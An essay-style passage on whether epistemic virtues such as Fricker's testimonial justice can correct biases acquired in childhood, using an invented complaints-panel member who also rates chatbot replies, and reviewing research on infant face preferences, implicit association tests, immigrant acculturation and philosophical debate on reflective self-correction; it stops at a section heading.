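# Whether epistemic virtues can correct biases acquired through early enculturation

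## Upbringing, bias and the virtues meant to correct it

Enculturation is how people learn a culture's habits, categories and values by growing up in it, mostly without instruction. They acquire assumptions about whom to trust, what counts as normal and which experiences have names long before they can examine them. An epistemic virtue is a stable disposition, such as open-mindedness, that makes someone a good knower or inquirer. Some philosophers think such virtues can later correct biases acquired in childhood. The best-known proposal is Miranda Fricker's, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She describes testimonial justice, which is giving speakers the credibility they deserve by neutralising the effect of prejudice, and hermeneutical justice, which is being alert to the possibility that a speaker is hard to understand because shared concepts are lacking.

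Martin, an invented example, grew up in a town where people soften everything they say. He now sits on a housing association's complaints panel, where a tenant called Dana reports that her neighbours are making her life miserable. She talks in short, flat sentences and keeps her eyes on the table. Martin thinks she is exaggerating, and if pressed for a reason he would say it was something in her manner. In the evenings he is paid to rate a chatbot's replies. One reply reads: "No. That is the wrong form. Send the other one." Martin marks it as rude, but someone from a blunter town would have marked it as clear. He did not think about where he grew up when making either judgment.

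Martin's evening verdict affects more people than his afternoon one. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with human feedback. This feedback comes from raters (many papers say "annotators"), whom a company pays to label texts or to say which of two replies is better, and it pushes the model towards the outputs they favour. No company can pay people to judge every reply a model produces during training, so engineers commonly use the raters' preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs roughly as the raters would. Those scores then steer the chatbot's training. If most raters hear bluntness as rudeness, blunt replies will tend to score low, and the chatbot may pad its answers even for users who would rather have them short. One rater like Martin makes little difference among a hundred with other habits, but a hundred raters who share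 his habits do affect how the chatbot replies.

### What a child takes in

The word "enculturation" comes from the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who described the process in *Les bases de l'anthropologie culturelle* (1950) as conscious or unconscious conditioning within the limits that a system of customs allows. On his account, a small child has little choice. Adults reward and punish, and the child imitates. It can protest, but it does not yet have the language to argue. What it learns becomes routine and seldom reaches consciousness again.

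Adults keep learning their culture until they die, in a process Herskovits called reconditioning. Unlike early learning, it is conscious and intermittent, and it affects only fragments of what the person knows. In his example, someone who learned to show respect by stepping off the path and turning his back when an elder passes may later deal with people who show it by looking a superior in the face. He then has to choose between the two customs, and he can do so because he has noticed that they differ. Martin hasn't noticed, as he listens to Dana, that there is a difference.

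Some early teaching is explicit. *Defining Enculturation*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, mentions caregivers who remind children to say "thank you" and who even teach them how to think and feel. Children learn much of the rest without a teacher. *Cultural Affordances* (Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer, 2016) cites decades of research showing that children as young as four already hold implicit biases about ethnicity and other social categories. An implicit bias is a social association or evaluation that researchers measure indirectly, for instance by reaction times, and that may differ from the views the person states. The children's biases match the dominant culture of their society, though their parents and teachers mostly never taught them explicitly. Children from minority groups typically prefer the dominant group to their own, which is hard to explain by loyalty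 or self-interest. Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer say that how children acquire these biases is still an open question.

They pick up mostly schemata, which are learned patterns of expectation that organise perception and judgement, such as stereotypes or scripts for how events go. Strauss and Quinn (1998), in *Schema theory and connectionism*, ask the reader to imagine two beer commercials, one with attractive, well-mannered people at a party and the other with potbellied lumberjacks joking loudly. Most readers will immediately assume that the lumberjacks are men, that they probably did not go to college and that their beer is the cheaper one. They may even picture flannel shirts. Readers supply these details, which are not in the description, from schemata they share with people who have had similar experiences, just as Martin supplied Dana's insincerity.

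A good hearer still needs his schemata. Fricker defines a stereotype neutrally, as a widely held association between a social group and one or more attributes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, she does so because a hearer has to judge quickly how far to trust a speaker, and cannot do it without generalisations, many of them reliable. It would also be a mistake to reject all inherited assumptions, meaning the schemata and beliefs that people hold because of their upbringing. Such an assumption may be true, false or true only locally. Martin's idea of how an honest person talks could be quite accurate for the town he comes from.

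### Two accounts of an epistemic virtue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* broadly defines intellectual, or epistemic, virtues as characteristics that promote intellectual flourishing or make for an excellent cognizer. Few philosophers dispute this, but they disagree about which characteristics qualify. Virtue reliabilists, such as Ernest Sosa, include faculties like perception, intuition and memory. Virtue responsibilists, such as Linda Zagzebski, mean cultivated character traits like conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

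The difference matters for Martin. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that ensures success, or makes it highly likely, in "appropriately normal conditions". Suppose that in Martin's home town people who spoke flatly and looked at the table usually were hiding something, and that he had learned to tell. A reliabilist would then count his ability to judge sincerity as a virtue, at least there. With Dana the conditions are no longer normal, and he gets wrong answers by using the same skill. He needs to correct for using it outside its range, but he can't tell this from the experience of using it, because it feels as trustworthy as before.

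A responsibilist would look at what sort of inquirer Martin is. In *On the Virtue of Epistemic Justice and the Vice of Epistemic Injustice*, Kotsonis (2022) treats epistemic justice as a character trait that requires both a motive and a competence. The just person wants to treat others fairly as knowers and is good at doing so. Kotsonis imagines a philosopher who sincerely means to credit the people whose ideas he borrows but is so absent-minded that he keeps crediting the wrong ones. We would hesitate to call him epistemically just. Martin may likewise want very much to be fair to Dana but lack the competence.

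Several philosophers doubt that anyone has to choose between the two accounts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes the distinction as less clear than it first looks, since the most plausible form of reliabilism will include many of the responsibilists' traits as virtues. For correcting bias, it seems right to keep both accounts. A corrective virtue is an epistemic virtue that counteracts a distortion already present in one's judgement. It requires both a trait that makes Martin look for an error and a faculty that gets the answer right once he looks. Fricker puts most weight on reflexivity, the practice of examining how one's own background and social position shape one's judgements. For Martin, that would mean asking how a man from his town tends to hear a woman from Dana's before he dismisses her.

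### Three senses of bias

What he would find by asking depends on what is wrong, and people use the word "bias" for at least three different faults.

A systematic error is a mistake that keeps going in the same direction. If Martin marked texts too harshly on some evenings and too leniently on others, his mistakes would mostly cancel over a few hundred texts, but they do not cancel if he marks every blunt text one point too rude. Adding more raters will not necessarily help either. Each score combines the right score, the rater's individual error and any bias that all the raters share. Averaging over more people shrinks the individual errors towards zero but leaves the shared bias unchanged. None of this requires ill will. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes a "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who spend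 a lot of time together to converge in how they judge the world. She regards it as innocent in itself, and even useful to people who inquire together, but harmful when unequal groups live apart, because the advantaged then converge on a view that leaves the others out.

If this is Martin's problem, the remedy is information. A colleague tells him that people where Dana comes from look down in front of a committee out of respect, and he reconsiders what she said.

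Information may not be enough to correct a prejudice. Fricker defines a negative identity prejudice as a disparaging association with a social group that resists counter-evidence because the person has a bad emotional stake in it. She borrows a case from Nomy Arpaly to distinguish prejudice from innocent error. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone believes that women are worse than men at abstract thought, and nothing he meets there contradicts it. He is wrong but not irrational. Then he goes to university and studies beside very capable women. If he still believes it after that, he is prejudiced, although the content of his belief hasn't changed. Suppose that Martin grew up hearing that people from Dana's part of town live off complaints, and that he rather enjoys thinking so. His colleague's remark about lowered eyes will not change his mind. He will remember that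 Dana has complained before, or that she would like a bigger flat. Somebody, preferably Martin, has to notice that prejudice is affecting his judgement and correct for it.

Martin may also have read Dana's manner correctly and bear her no ill will, yet still not understand her complaint. She says that the neighbours make dozens of small remarks a week, none of which would bother anyone by itself. Martin knows what an insult is and what a joke is, but he has no concept of a wrong made up entirely of trifles, so he thinks she is upset about nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which husbands, doctors and friends treated mothers with post-partum depression with suspicion because medicine had not yet recognised the condition and they had no concept of it. Telling Martin about eye contact would not help here. Telling him to search himself for prejudice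 could even do harm, since he would find none and conclude that he had been fair. He needs to learn the missing concept, from Dana or someone else, and to have the patience not to judge her complaint until he does.

Raters run into all of these faults. Better instructions may correct the habit of marking blunt texts as rude, but they probably won't correct a rater who marks down a dialect because he despises its speakers. A rater who meets affectionate mock insults between friends, on a form that offers only "polite" and "rude", cannot answer correctly until somebody adds a category. The faults also occur together. Many of the mothers whom doctors could not understand also faced prejudice against women, and Fricker counts them as doubly wronged.

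### Undo, override, compensate

Suppose that Dana comes back a year later and the panel treats her fairly. That could have come about in quite different ways.

Martin may have spent the year working with people who talk as Dana does, until flat speech stopped sounding evasive to him. The correction has then *undone* the schema. Fricker describes a similar case, in which a hearer is put off by a stranger's way of speaking but stops reacting to it once they become friends, without having reflected on it. Alternatively, Dana may still sound evasive to Martin, but he notices the reaction, remembers that it is unreliable, and does not let it count against her. He has then *overridden* the schema by blocking its effect on this one judgement. A third possibility is that Martin has neither changed nor noticed anything and again finds Dana unconvincing, but the association has since put people of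 other backgrounds on the panel, and their votes outweigh his. In that case a procedure *compensates* for the schema in the final result.

Dana may not care which of the three it was, but the difference affects what one can expect of Martin next. If his schema is gone, he will also be fairer in the shop and on the bus, where he is not trying to be. An override works only when he notices the reaction and has attention to spare, so it will probably fail when he is tired or hurried. Compensation changes nothing outside the procedure, so Martin is as biased at home as he was before. The three grades also require different evidence, since a fairer verdict is compatible with all of them. To show an override, one has to look at Martin's own judgement before anybody adjusts it. To show that a schema has gone, one has to test him when he is not monitoring himself, preferably some time later. Fricker's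 word "neutralise" does not settle which grade is meant, since someone can neutralise a prejudice in a judgement and keep the prejudice.

Any of these corrections can also go too far. If Dana really is exaggerating, and Martin has resolved to believe people like her, he will make the opposite mistake and believe her too readily.

### Why the question is open

Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, argues that culture filters how people think and act, and that a bad culture keeps them from properly seeing what is valuable. In a talk abstract that Occidental College published, she asks how, if ideology shapes our cognition, we can gain the moral knowledge we need to criticise the culture behind it. The virtues face the same difficulty. Martin has to exercise reflexivity with the judgement that his upbringing formed. When he asks himself whether he was fair to Dana, he relies on the same sense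 of what an honest person sounds like that made him doubt her, so he will probably conclude that he was, whether or not that sense is biased.

Good intentions may not be enough to correct a bias acquired through upbringing. Kotsonis considers the objection that a person could care about the truth as much as anyone can and still not know how prejudice affects their beliefs. José Medina adds that people can be ignorant of their own ignorance, and explains this largely by the social groups they belong to. If that is right, the people who most need a corrective virtue often have the least reason to think they need one.

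Fricker answers that a hearer's sensibility is a "passive inheritance" only at first. When new experience of other people clashes with it, a responsible hearer adjusts it. A person's beliefs can also clash with the images in their head, as in her example of a feminist who believes in equality but still finds herself cool towards women who run for office. Once the feminist notices the conflict, she can use her belief to correct the image. An image can also correct a belief. Huckleberry Finn believes that the slave Jim did wrong to escape, but still sees him as a fellow human being. Martin's parents presumably taught him to hear people out as well as to distrust a flat voice, and he could use the first lesson to correct the second.

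This is a good reply to anyone who claims that correction from inside is impossible, but it does not show how often people notice such conflicts, whether they resolve them in favour of the better things they learned, or how long the result lasts. Those questions need experiments, and the answers depend heavily on how deep early learning goes and how much of it stays open to change.

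## How upbringing instils assumptions and how fixed they are

Babies start to treat some faces as more familiar than others within months of birth. In *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces*, Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2005) used a visual preference test to measure how long babies looked at different faces. Newborns had no preference between faces from their own ethnic group and those from other groups, but three-month-olds looked longer at faces from their own group.

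In their first three months the infants had seen mostly one kind of face, and comparisons between places suggest that this exposure explains the preference. Kinzler and Spelke (2011) describe research in which infants of African descent living in Africa, where most faces around them are Black, looked longer at Black faces than at White ones, while Ethiopian infants born in Israel looked equally at both. Similarly, infants whose main carer is a woman look longer at women's faces, but those whose main carer is a man may not. *Cross-Race Preferences for Same-Race Faces Extend Beyond the African Versus Caucasian Contrast* (Kelly, Liu and colleagues, 2007) reports an own-group preference in Chinese three-month-olds who had seen only Chinese faces.

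Not every study has found that infants prefer faces of their own race. *Modeling Infant i's Look on Trial t* reports on infants followed from three to nine months. At three months they had no significant preference overall, though those who took short looks favoured their own race and those who took long looks favoured the other. At six and nine months they looked longer at faces of the other race. Babies may stare at a face because they like it or because they find it strange. Looking times are therefore better evidence that babies notice a difference than that they care about it, and it would be a stretch to call any of this prejudice.

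### From exposure to habit

Exposure also affects which differences a child can see. According to *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing in the First Year*, three-month-olds can tell individual faces apart in several racial groups. White six-month-olds can still distinguish Asian faces but not African-American ones, and by nine months infants can distinguish faces only within their own group. The child now has categories, but sees distinct individuals only in the familiar one. Researchers disagree about the exact timing because different methods give different ages.

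Other people then teach the child what to think of the categories. *A Chip Off the Old Block* notes that infants in their first year already prefer people who speak their language, and toys that such a person has picked, so they have begun to learn whose choices to copy. The article also reports that parents' subtle ethnic prejudice predicts their children's implicit prejudice. That fits imitation but doesn't prove it, since parents and children also share a neighbourhood, a television and a circle of friends.

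Reward and punishment teach children how to behave and also what not to say, which makes it hard to find out what a child thinks by asking. Much of the research therefore relies on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share a key with bad ones. In another, the pairings are swapped. The score, called D, is the difference in average response time between the two rounds, divided by the spread of the person's response times. A score above zero means the person was faster when the group that society usually prefers shared a key with good words.

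Baron and Banaji (2006), in *The Development of Implicit Attitudes*, gave White American six-year-olds and ten-year-olds a child version of the Implicit Association Test, which infers preferences from how fast people sort items, and also tested adults. All three groups showed an equally strong implicit preference for White people. The six-year-olds also openly stated this preference, but the ten-year-olds stated much less of one and the adults stated none. The older participants may have changed their minds, or they may have learned that people disapprove of such remarks, but in either case their implicit preference was no weaker.

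Williams and Steele (2017) point out that the test is limited because it requires children to sort people by race on purpose. A six-year-old who associates White faces with good words during the task may pay little attention to race in the playground.

By the last step the child has a habit that no longer feels like a belief. Strauss and Quinn's readers pictured the lumberjacks in the beer commercial as men without having to infer it. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used *habitus* for the lasting dispositions that people acquire by living in particular conditions and then experience as the way things are done. Paul DiMaggio, an American sociologist, argued that people rely on schemata most of the time and deliberate when something draws their attention to a problem, when they are unhappy with how things are, or when a schema plainly fails. None of those conditions holds for Martin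 while he listens to Dana. His schema gives him an answer at once, and nobody on the panel objects to it.

Haslanger treats schemata as public as well as mental, because a group's practices and surroundings keep them in use. If she is right, people never really finish acquiring them. People in Martin's town taught him to hear flat speech as evasive when he was four, and they reinforced it every week until he left.

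### Stereotypes that arrive later

Some schemata cannot form in infancy because they need concepts that infants lack. In 2017, Lin Bian, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Andrei Cimpian tested for one such schema, the association of brilliance with men, in children aged five to seven in the Midwestern United States. According to *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype*, girls aged six and seven were less likely than boys of the same age to attribute brilliance to their own gender, but there was no such difference at five. Another team replicated the result with five- and six-year-olds in the Northeast, and a third team used the IAT and found the association in nine- and ten-year-olds and in adults.

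The age is not quite the same everywhere. *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children* studied children aged four to seven and reports a similar stereotype at about seven, with somewhat different results for photographs and stick figures. We can conclude little from a one-year difference between two countries and two sets of pictures. Still, a girl who doesn't have this idea at five but has it at six must have picked it up from somewhere, and *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* describes these stereotypes as beliefs widely shared within a culture that have little basis in fact.

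### Why stable scores do not prove permanence

Psychologists used to assume that implicit attitudes build up slowly, as a person meets the same association thousands of times. Dunham (2008) argues against this because adults would then have much stronger implicit attitudes than six-year-olds, and they don't. Implicit preferences appear early and then change very little. *Two Signatures of Implicit Intergroup Attitudes* reports four experiments with 883 participants from two cultures, in which children's implicit attitudes already had the same form as adults'. Members of the dominant majority favoured their own group at every age, while members of a disadvantaged minority had no preference for theirs from the time they first sorted people by race. So even young children seem to respond to a group's standing as well as to whether they belong to it.

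These experiments compare people of different ages in the same society, which keeps supplying the same associations. A constant score across ages therefore does not show that the associations are fixed by age six. Scores would stay constant if early learning were permanent, but also if it faded within a year and the surroundings kept renewing it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to study people whose surroundings changed.

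*Sources of implicit and explicit intergroup race bias among African-American children* reports that, among Black students in the United States, young adults at a historically Black college had an average implicit preference for Black people of 0.23, while those at a racially mixed college averaged 0.05, which is indistinguishable from no preference. I think this is only weak evidence that surroundings affect implicit preferences, because the gap between the two groups is only about one and a half times its standard error, and students choose their colleges.

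### People who changed countries

Immigrants offer a better test, because their surroundings change abruptly and at different ages. In *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011) asked whether there is a sensitive period, a stage of development when people take on a new culture more readily than they do later. Earlier studies had found that people who moved as children felt more at home in the new country. But those studies interviewed people of about the same age, so those who had arrived youngest had also been there longest, and either fact could explain the result.

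Cheung and his colleagues therefore recruited 232 immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver who had arrived at ages ranging from 1 to 50 and had lived in Canada for between 2 and 39 years. They each filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they identified with Canadian and with Chinese culture, with items such as whether they enjoyed typical North American jokes. People who had arrived before the age of about fourteen and a half identified more with Canadian culture the longer they had lived in Canada, but length of stay made no significant difference among those who had arrived later.

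If this generalises, it matters whether Martin left his town at ten or at thirty. The finding calls for caution, though, because the researchers questioned each person only once, so they compared different people rather than tracking change in the same ones. Families who emigrated with small children may have differed from people who came at forty, in income or in their reasons for leaving. Child arrivals also went to Canadian schools and joined Canadian teams, so a year in Vancouver exposed them to more of the culture than it did a middle-aged newcomer. A later test with an online sample of US immigrants again found that people had acculturated less if they arrived older and more if they had stayed longer, but it found no window closing at around fourteen.

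Language could account for part of the pattern too. *Age at Arrival, English Proficiency, and Social Assimilation among US Immigrants* uses 2000 census data and attributes differences between younger and older arrivals, such as how often they marry outside their group, to how well they speak English. Cheung and colleagues controlled for English proficiency, but only as participants rated it themselves, and they concede that a finer measure might have changed their results.

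Their less-noticed result was that identification with Chinese culture did not depend on age at arrival or on years in Canada. People who had come as small children and had grown to feel Canadian still identified with Chinese culture about as much as the other participants did. On this measure they had added a second culture without losing the first, although Vancouver's large Chinese community may have helped them keep it. If schemata behave the same way, a person who moves may learn to hear flat speech as honest and still, in some moods or company, hear it as evasive. But identification is not a schema, and someone who enjoys Canadian jokes can still judge a stranger's sincerity just as he learned to in childhood.

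### A country that changed around its people

Surroundings can also change while people stay where they are. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed more than 7.1 million tests that US volunteers took between 2007 and 2020 on Project Implicit, the website that hosts the IAT. Implicit bias against gay people fell by 65 percent, implicit race bias by 26 percent and implicit skin-tone bias by 25 percent. Implicit attitudes to old age, disability and body weight hardly changed. Openly stated attitudes changed on all six topics, by between 22 percent for age and 98 percent for race.

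The trends remained when Charlesworth and Banaji reweighted each year's sample to the same mix of age, gender, race, education and politics, so changes in the mix of visitors on these traits do not explain them. The trends also did not come only from younger generations replacing older ones. In the data from before 2020, attitudes usually shifted within generations as well, faster in the younger ones. Many of these people had grown up when hostility to gay people was ordinary, yet as adults their generation came to score lower on it. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that early learning is permanent.

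The improvement did not last. The working paper *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) added data from 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024. Bias rose on every topic, including attitudes to transgender people, which the earlier analysis had not covered. The researchers had projected from the earlier trend that implicit bias against gay people would drop by another 44 percent, but it rose by 9 percent.

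| Implicit attitude | D score, 2007 to 2020 (Charlesworth and Banaji) | D score, 2021 to 2024 (Charlesworth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.33 to 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Race | 0.33 to 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Skin tone | 0.33 to 0.24 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Age | 0.45 to 0.41 | 0.43 to 0.44 |
| Disability | 0.50 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Body weight | 0.47 to 0.47 (from 2010) | 0.46 to 0.48 |

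The reversals are small beside the earlier declines, and some of the percentages make them look larger than they are. Stated race bias rose by 79 percent, for example, but only from −0.04 to −0.01 on a scale from −3 to +3. Even so, the direction is the same throughout, which suggests that an inherited bias can return after people have shed it. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity and hostile political rhetoric together caused the reversal, but they admit that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

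### What a score says about one person

We can learn little about Martin from a fall in the national average. Suppose he takes the race IAT and scores 0.73, one standard deviation above the average of 0.29 in the data for 2007 to 2020. How much he should worry depends partly on test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's scores agree when they take the test twice. Psychologists still argue about how reliable the IAT is in this sense. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the best guess for Martin's second score would be about 0.51, and his actual second score would fall outside the range from 0.13 to 0.89 about one time in three, even if nothing about him had changed. Someone who gave him a course on fairness between the two tests could easily credit the course with the drop, which is one reason training experiments need control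 groups.

Critics of the IAT also object that an individual's score only weakly predicts what that person does. If the correlation with some behaviour were 0.2, the score would account for 4 percent of the variation in it, which is too little to decide whether someone may sit on a complaints panel. Some evidence links scores to behaviour in children. *The Reliability of Child-Friendly Race-Attitude Implicit Association Tests* mentions that White eight- to eleven-year-olds with more positive implicit attitudes to other races tended to report more friends of other races, though the friendships may have produced the attitudes.

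Averages over many people avoid much of this problem. About 17,600 people a month took the race test between 2007 and 2020, so the chance error in a monthly average is roughly 0.003, far less than the fall of 0.09 over the whole period. Charlesworth and colleagues say that scores for whole populations correlate moderately to strongly with important outcomes, while the debate about individuals continues. Some psychologists go further and think implicit bias is a property of places more than of people. Several of the test's defenders have ties to Project Implicit, which collects the data. Kurdi and Banaji (2022) disclose in *Implicit social cognition* that Kurdi sits on its scientific advisory committee and that Banaji served on its board for some months.

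Averaging and reweighting cannot turn the website's visitors into a random sample, because they were volunteers, two thirds of them women and most of them with a college education. The researchers also did not follow the same people over the years, so when a generation's average falls, the data cannot show whether everyone changed a little or a minority changed a lot.

### Which schemata look changeable

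The attitudes people state openly about groups seem to change most easily. Stated bias against disabled people fell by 37 percent between 2007 and 2020, while implicit bias against them fell by 2 percent. Implicit attitudes about sexuality, race and skin tone have moved in both directions, while those about age, disability and weight have mostly stayed the same. Nobody has firmly established why. One plausible explanation is that Americans argued publicly about race and gay rights throughout those years, and changed the law on marriage, while there was no comparable upheaval over fatness or old age. But six topics in one country are too few to test this.

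Gender stereotypes fall in between. Charlesworth estimated that at past rates the implicit association of men with careers and women with family would take at least 134 years to disappear, and the association of men with science and women with the arts at least 37. Given what happened to the forecast for sexuality, these figures are best read as describing how slowly the stereotypes have changed so far.

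All of this research measures how people evaluate large social groups, or what they associate with them. Martin's trouble with Dana comes from his learned sense of how a sincere person speaks and where she looks. Neither the IAT nor the immigrants' questionnaires measured anything like it. This sense might change faster than race bias, since he could test it against people he comes to know well, or more slowly, since there are no public campaigns to change how people interpret eye contact.

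The role of age is just as uncertain. Younger Americans' attitudes generally changed fastest while bias was falling, and on sexuality and race they also changed fastest when bias began to rise. Young minds may be more plastic, as the idea of a sensitive period implies. Or young people may pay more attention to their peers or spend more time where new norms are spreading, in which case an adult with the same peers and surroundings would change as quickly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including some who changed surroundings at twelve and others at forty, and measure both how they judge others and which culture they identify with.

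## Correcting a judgement by reflection

Twenty years in another town may change how Martin hears people, but Dana's complaint is on this afternoon's agenda. Fricker thinks a hearer can correct a judgement while making it, even if he keeps the prejudice behind it. Her main example, from the chapter *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007), is taken from Anthony Minghella's screenplay for *The Talented Mr Ripley*.

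Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée, Marge Sherwood, suspects that his friend Tom Ripley murdered him. She has good reason, because Ripley has Dickie's rings, which Dickie had told her he would never take off. Dickie's father, Herbert, dismisses her by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts," although she is right about Ripley.

On Fricker's reading, Greenleaf may well mean no harm. He is a man of the 1950s who sees a young woman under great strain and tries to bring her round to what he thinks is a more objective view. If asked, he might even deny that women are irrational. But he and the people around him share a picture of women as more intuitive than rational, and such pictures can affect what people do even when they don't believe them. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, his disbelief also turns Marge into the emotional woman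 he takes her for, which makes his low opinion of her testimony look correct.

### The naive and the corrective form

Greenleaf lacks testimonial justice, which Fricker thinks people can have in a naive or a corrective form. A hearer with the naive form has no prejudice to begin with. Alfano (2015), in *Becoming Less Unreasonable*, sees little hope of that, because infants' perception of other races' faces narrows before they learn to talk. That inference is a little hasty, since a baby who cannot tell two strangers apart does not yet distrust either of them. Martin could also be naive about some groups and not others. If nobody in his town ever talked about Finns, he would presumably listen to a Finn without prejudice. But he is not naive about flat voices, and Sullivan and Alfano, in *Negative Epistemic Exemplars*, point out that people cannot recover naivety once they have lost it.

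Martin therefore needs the corrective form. A hearer who has it suspects that a prejudice is lowering the credibility he gives a speaker, and he raises that credibility to the level he would have given without the prejudice. In a passage quoted in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* (Carmona, 2022), Fricker calls this a guiding ideal. She admits that the hearer often won't know how much to raise it. In that case he can hold his judgement more tentatively or suspend it. If he has to reach a verdict, as Martin does, he can look for more evidence.

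Correcting for a familiar prejudice may become automatic, but unfamiliar ones still require deliberate reflection, so even a very good hearer will probably have the virtue only in part.

Auerback (2021), in *Just How Testimonial, Epistemic, Or Correctable Is Testimonial Injustice?*, objects that Fricker has not shown how a virtue could work as a method of correction. Answering him requires knowing what a correction consists of, which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke analysed in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994). They define mental contamination as unwanted judgements, emotions or behaviour that result from mental processes people are unaware of or cannot control. To remove it, a person has to notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the response.

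Wilson and Brekke also reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about a biasing influence. They describe the results as seemingly contradictory in a passage quoted by Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010). Awareness eliminated the contamination in some studies, but in others people still adjusted too little. These results are less puzzling if a warning helps people notice an influence but not judge its size.

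### Noticing the influence

Dana's voice and lowered eyes seem evasive to Martin because of the years he has spent listening to other people. He does not notice this influence when she speaks, and if anyone asks why he doubts her, he can give her manner as the reason.

Telling him that everyone is prone to bias may not help much, because people tend to think they are less biased than others. *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, reports that participants rated themselves as less prone to a series of common biases than the average American and than their own classmates. In another study in the paper, participants compared themselves with their peers, mostly favourably, and then read a description of the tendency to rate oneself too favourably. Most of those who had rated themselves favourably still insisted that their ratings were accurate or even too modest.

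Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that more able participants had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. Participants without a blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so Martin could admit that he is as biased as other people and still misjudge Dana. Training may help more than intelligence does. *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue* (Madva, 2019) cites studies in which games designed to reduce biases, including the blind spot, had lasting effects.

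Sherman (2016), in *There's No Justice*, doubts that the stable disposition Fricker describes exists at all, and argues that her account would give poor guidance even if it did. His main argument, which both Madva and Sullivan and Alfano restate, runs roughly as follows when applied to Martin:

1. To correct his judgement, Martin has to think that he is giving Dana less credibility than she deserves.
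2. If he thought that she deserved more, he would already have given her more.
3. So whenever he examines his present judgement of her, it will seem right to him.
4. So he will never find an occasion to correct it, and any adjustment will look unjustified.

Sherman refers here to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying something like "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." He concludes that "your own present judgments will always seem correct to you", and he expects reflection to entrench Martin's doubts more often than remove them. Alfano illustrates the worry, which on this view applies to all of us, with John Boehner, who told an interviewer while Speaker of the US House of Representatives that he was the most reasonable and responsible person in Washington.

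Madva replies that this misdescribes people, many of whom regularly feel a conflict between their spontaneous reactions and what they believe on reflection. The argument wrongly assumes that Martin has only one judgement of Dana. If he concludes on reflection that she deserves more credibility, his considered verdict will change at once, but she may still sound evasive to him, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Martin can also correct his judgement without finding anything wrong with it in particular, if he knows that he tends to underrate people who talk as Dana does. Someone who knows that their bathroom scales read two kilos low can likewise correct today's number without seeing anything odd about it.

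He still has to find out about the tendency somehow. Fricker wrote that the first step towards less prejudiced perception can only be critical reflection. Madva, who defends most of her account, thinks she is wrong to put reflection first, because another person or an outside event usually has to supply the counter-evidence that prompts it. Most of us, for example, have taken someone for a liar and later discovered that they were telling the truth. Once they have begun to reflect, Madva thinks, people can improve with practice, as basketball players do at free throws, although nobody scores every time.

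But Martin gets less feedback than a basketball player, who sees every miss. If he persuades the panel to dismiss Dana's complaint, nobody investigates it, and he will probably never learn that she was right. He gets feedback mainly about the people he believed, so experience will teach him much more about trusting too readily than about trusting too little.

Carmona suggests that hearers should get more evidence by continuing the conversation. In her example, a physics teacher called Magan listens to a group presentation and has the impression that Neetu, the only girl in the class, doesn't understand the project as a whole. Before marking her down, he asks her a question that she can answer only if she understands it, and she answers well. Magan doesn't need to suspect himself of prejudice to do this. He may just be a careful marker who likes to be able to explain his grades.

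This avoids the blind spot, but it works best where the hearer can easily check the answer, as Magan, who knows physics, can. If Martin asks Dana whether she is sure, she will answer in the same flat voice and he will doubt her again. He would do better to ask for the dates of the remarks or the name of someone who heard them.

Alfano concedes more to Sherman and looks to other people for help. He cites experiments in which confronting people about their biased responses seemed to reduce them, and he recommends negative role models. Sherman had warned that we tend to admire people who are unjust in the same ways as we are. Alfano makes use of this tendency, since Martin can see his own faults in someone he admires and resembles. He suggests asking "What mistake would my dad make?" The question suits inherited assumptions particularly well, because Martin may have learned to distrust flat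 voices from his father, and it is probably easier to notice the habit in his father than in himself.

### Wanting to correct it

Martin may notice the influence and be content with it. If he thinks that people who speak flatly are usually hiding something, he will regard his reaction as experience and want to keep it, as a doctor wants to remember what measles looks like. He will try to correct the influence only if he regards it as unwanted, and for that he needs some reason to think that it misleads him here. A man with an emotional stake in the stereotype will resist such reasons.

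Good examples may not change Martin's mind. Sullivan and Alfano quote the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini, who argues that the people furthest from intellectual virtue are the least likely to pay attention to virtuous people, and that such examples may only demoralise them or make them more conceited. Good hearers are also hard to spot. Martin would insult Dana if he made it obvious that he was trying to believe her. A hearer who corrects himself well therefore hides the effort, and others can't see what to copy.

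According to Alfano, people can commit themselves to fairness by confronting somebody else about a bias, because others can then hold them to the same standard. If Martin told a colleague in front of the panel that she had been too quick to dismiss a tenant, he would find it awkward to dismiss Dana just as quickly ten minutes later. But he might then care mostly about looking consistent, which only requires him to avoid mistakes that the panel can see.

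### Knowing its direction and size

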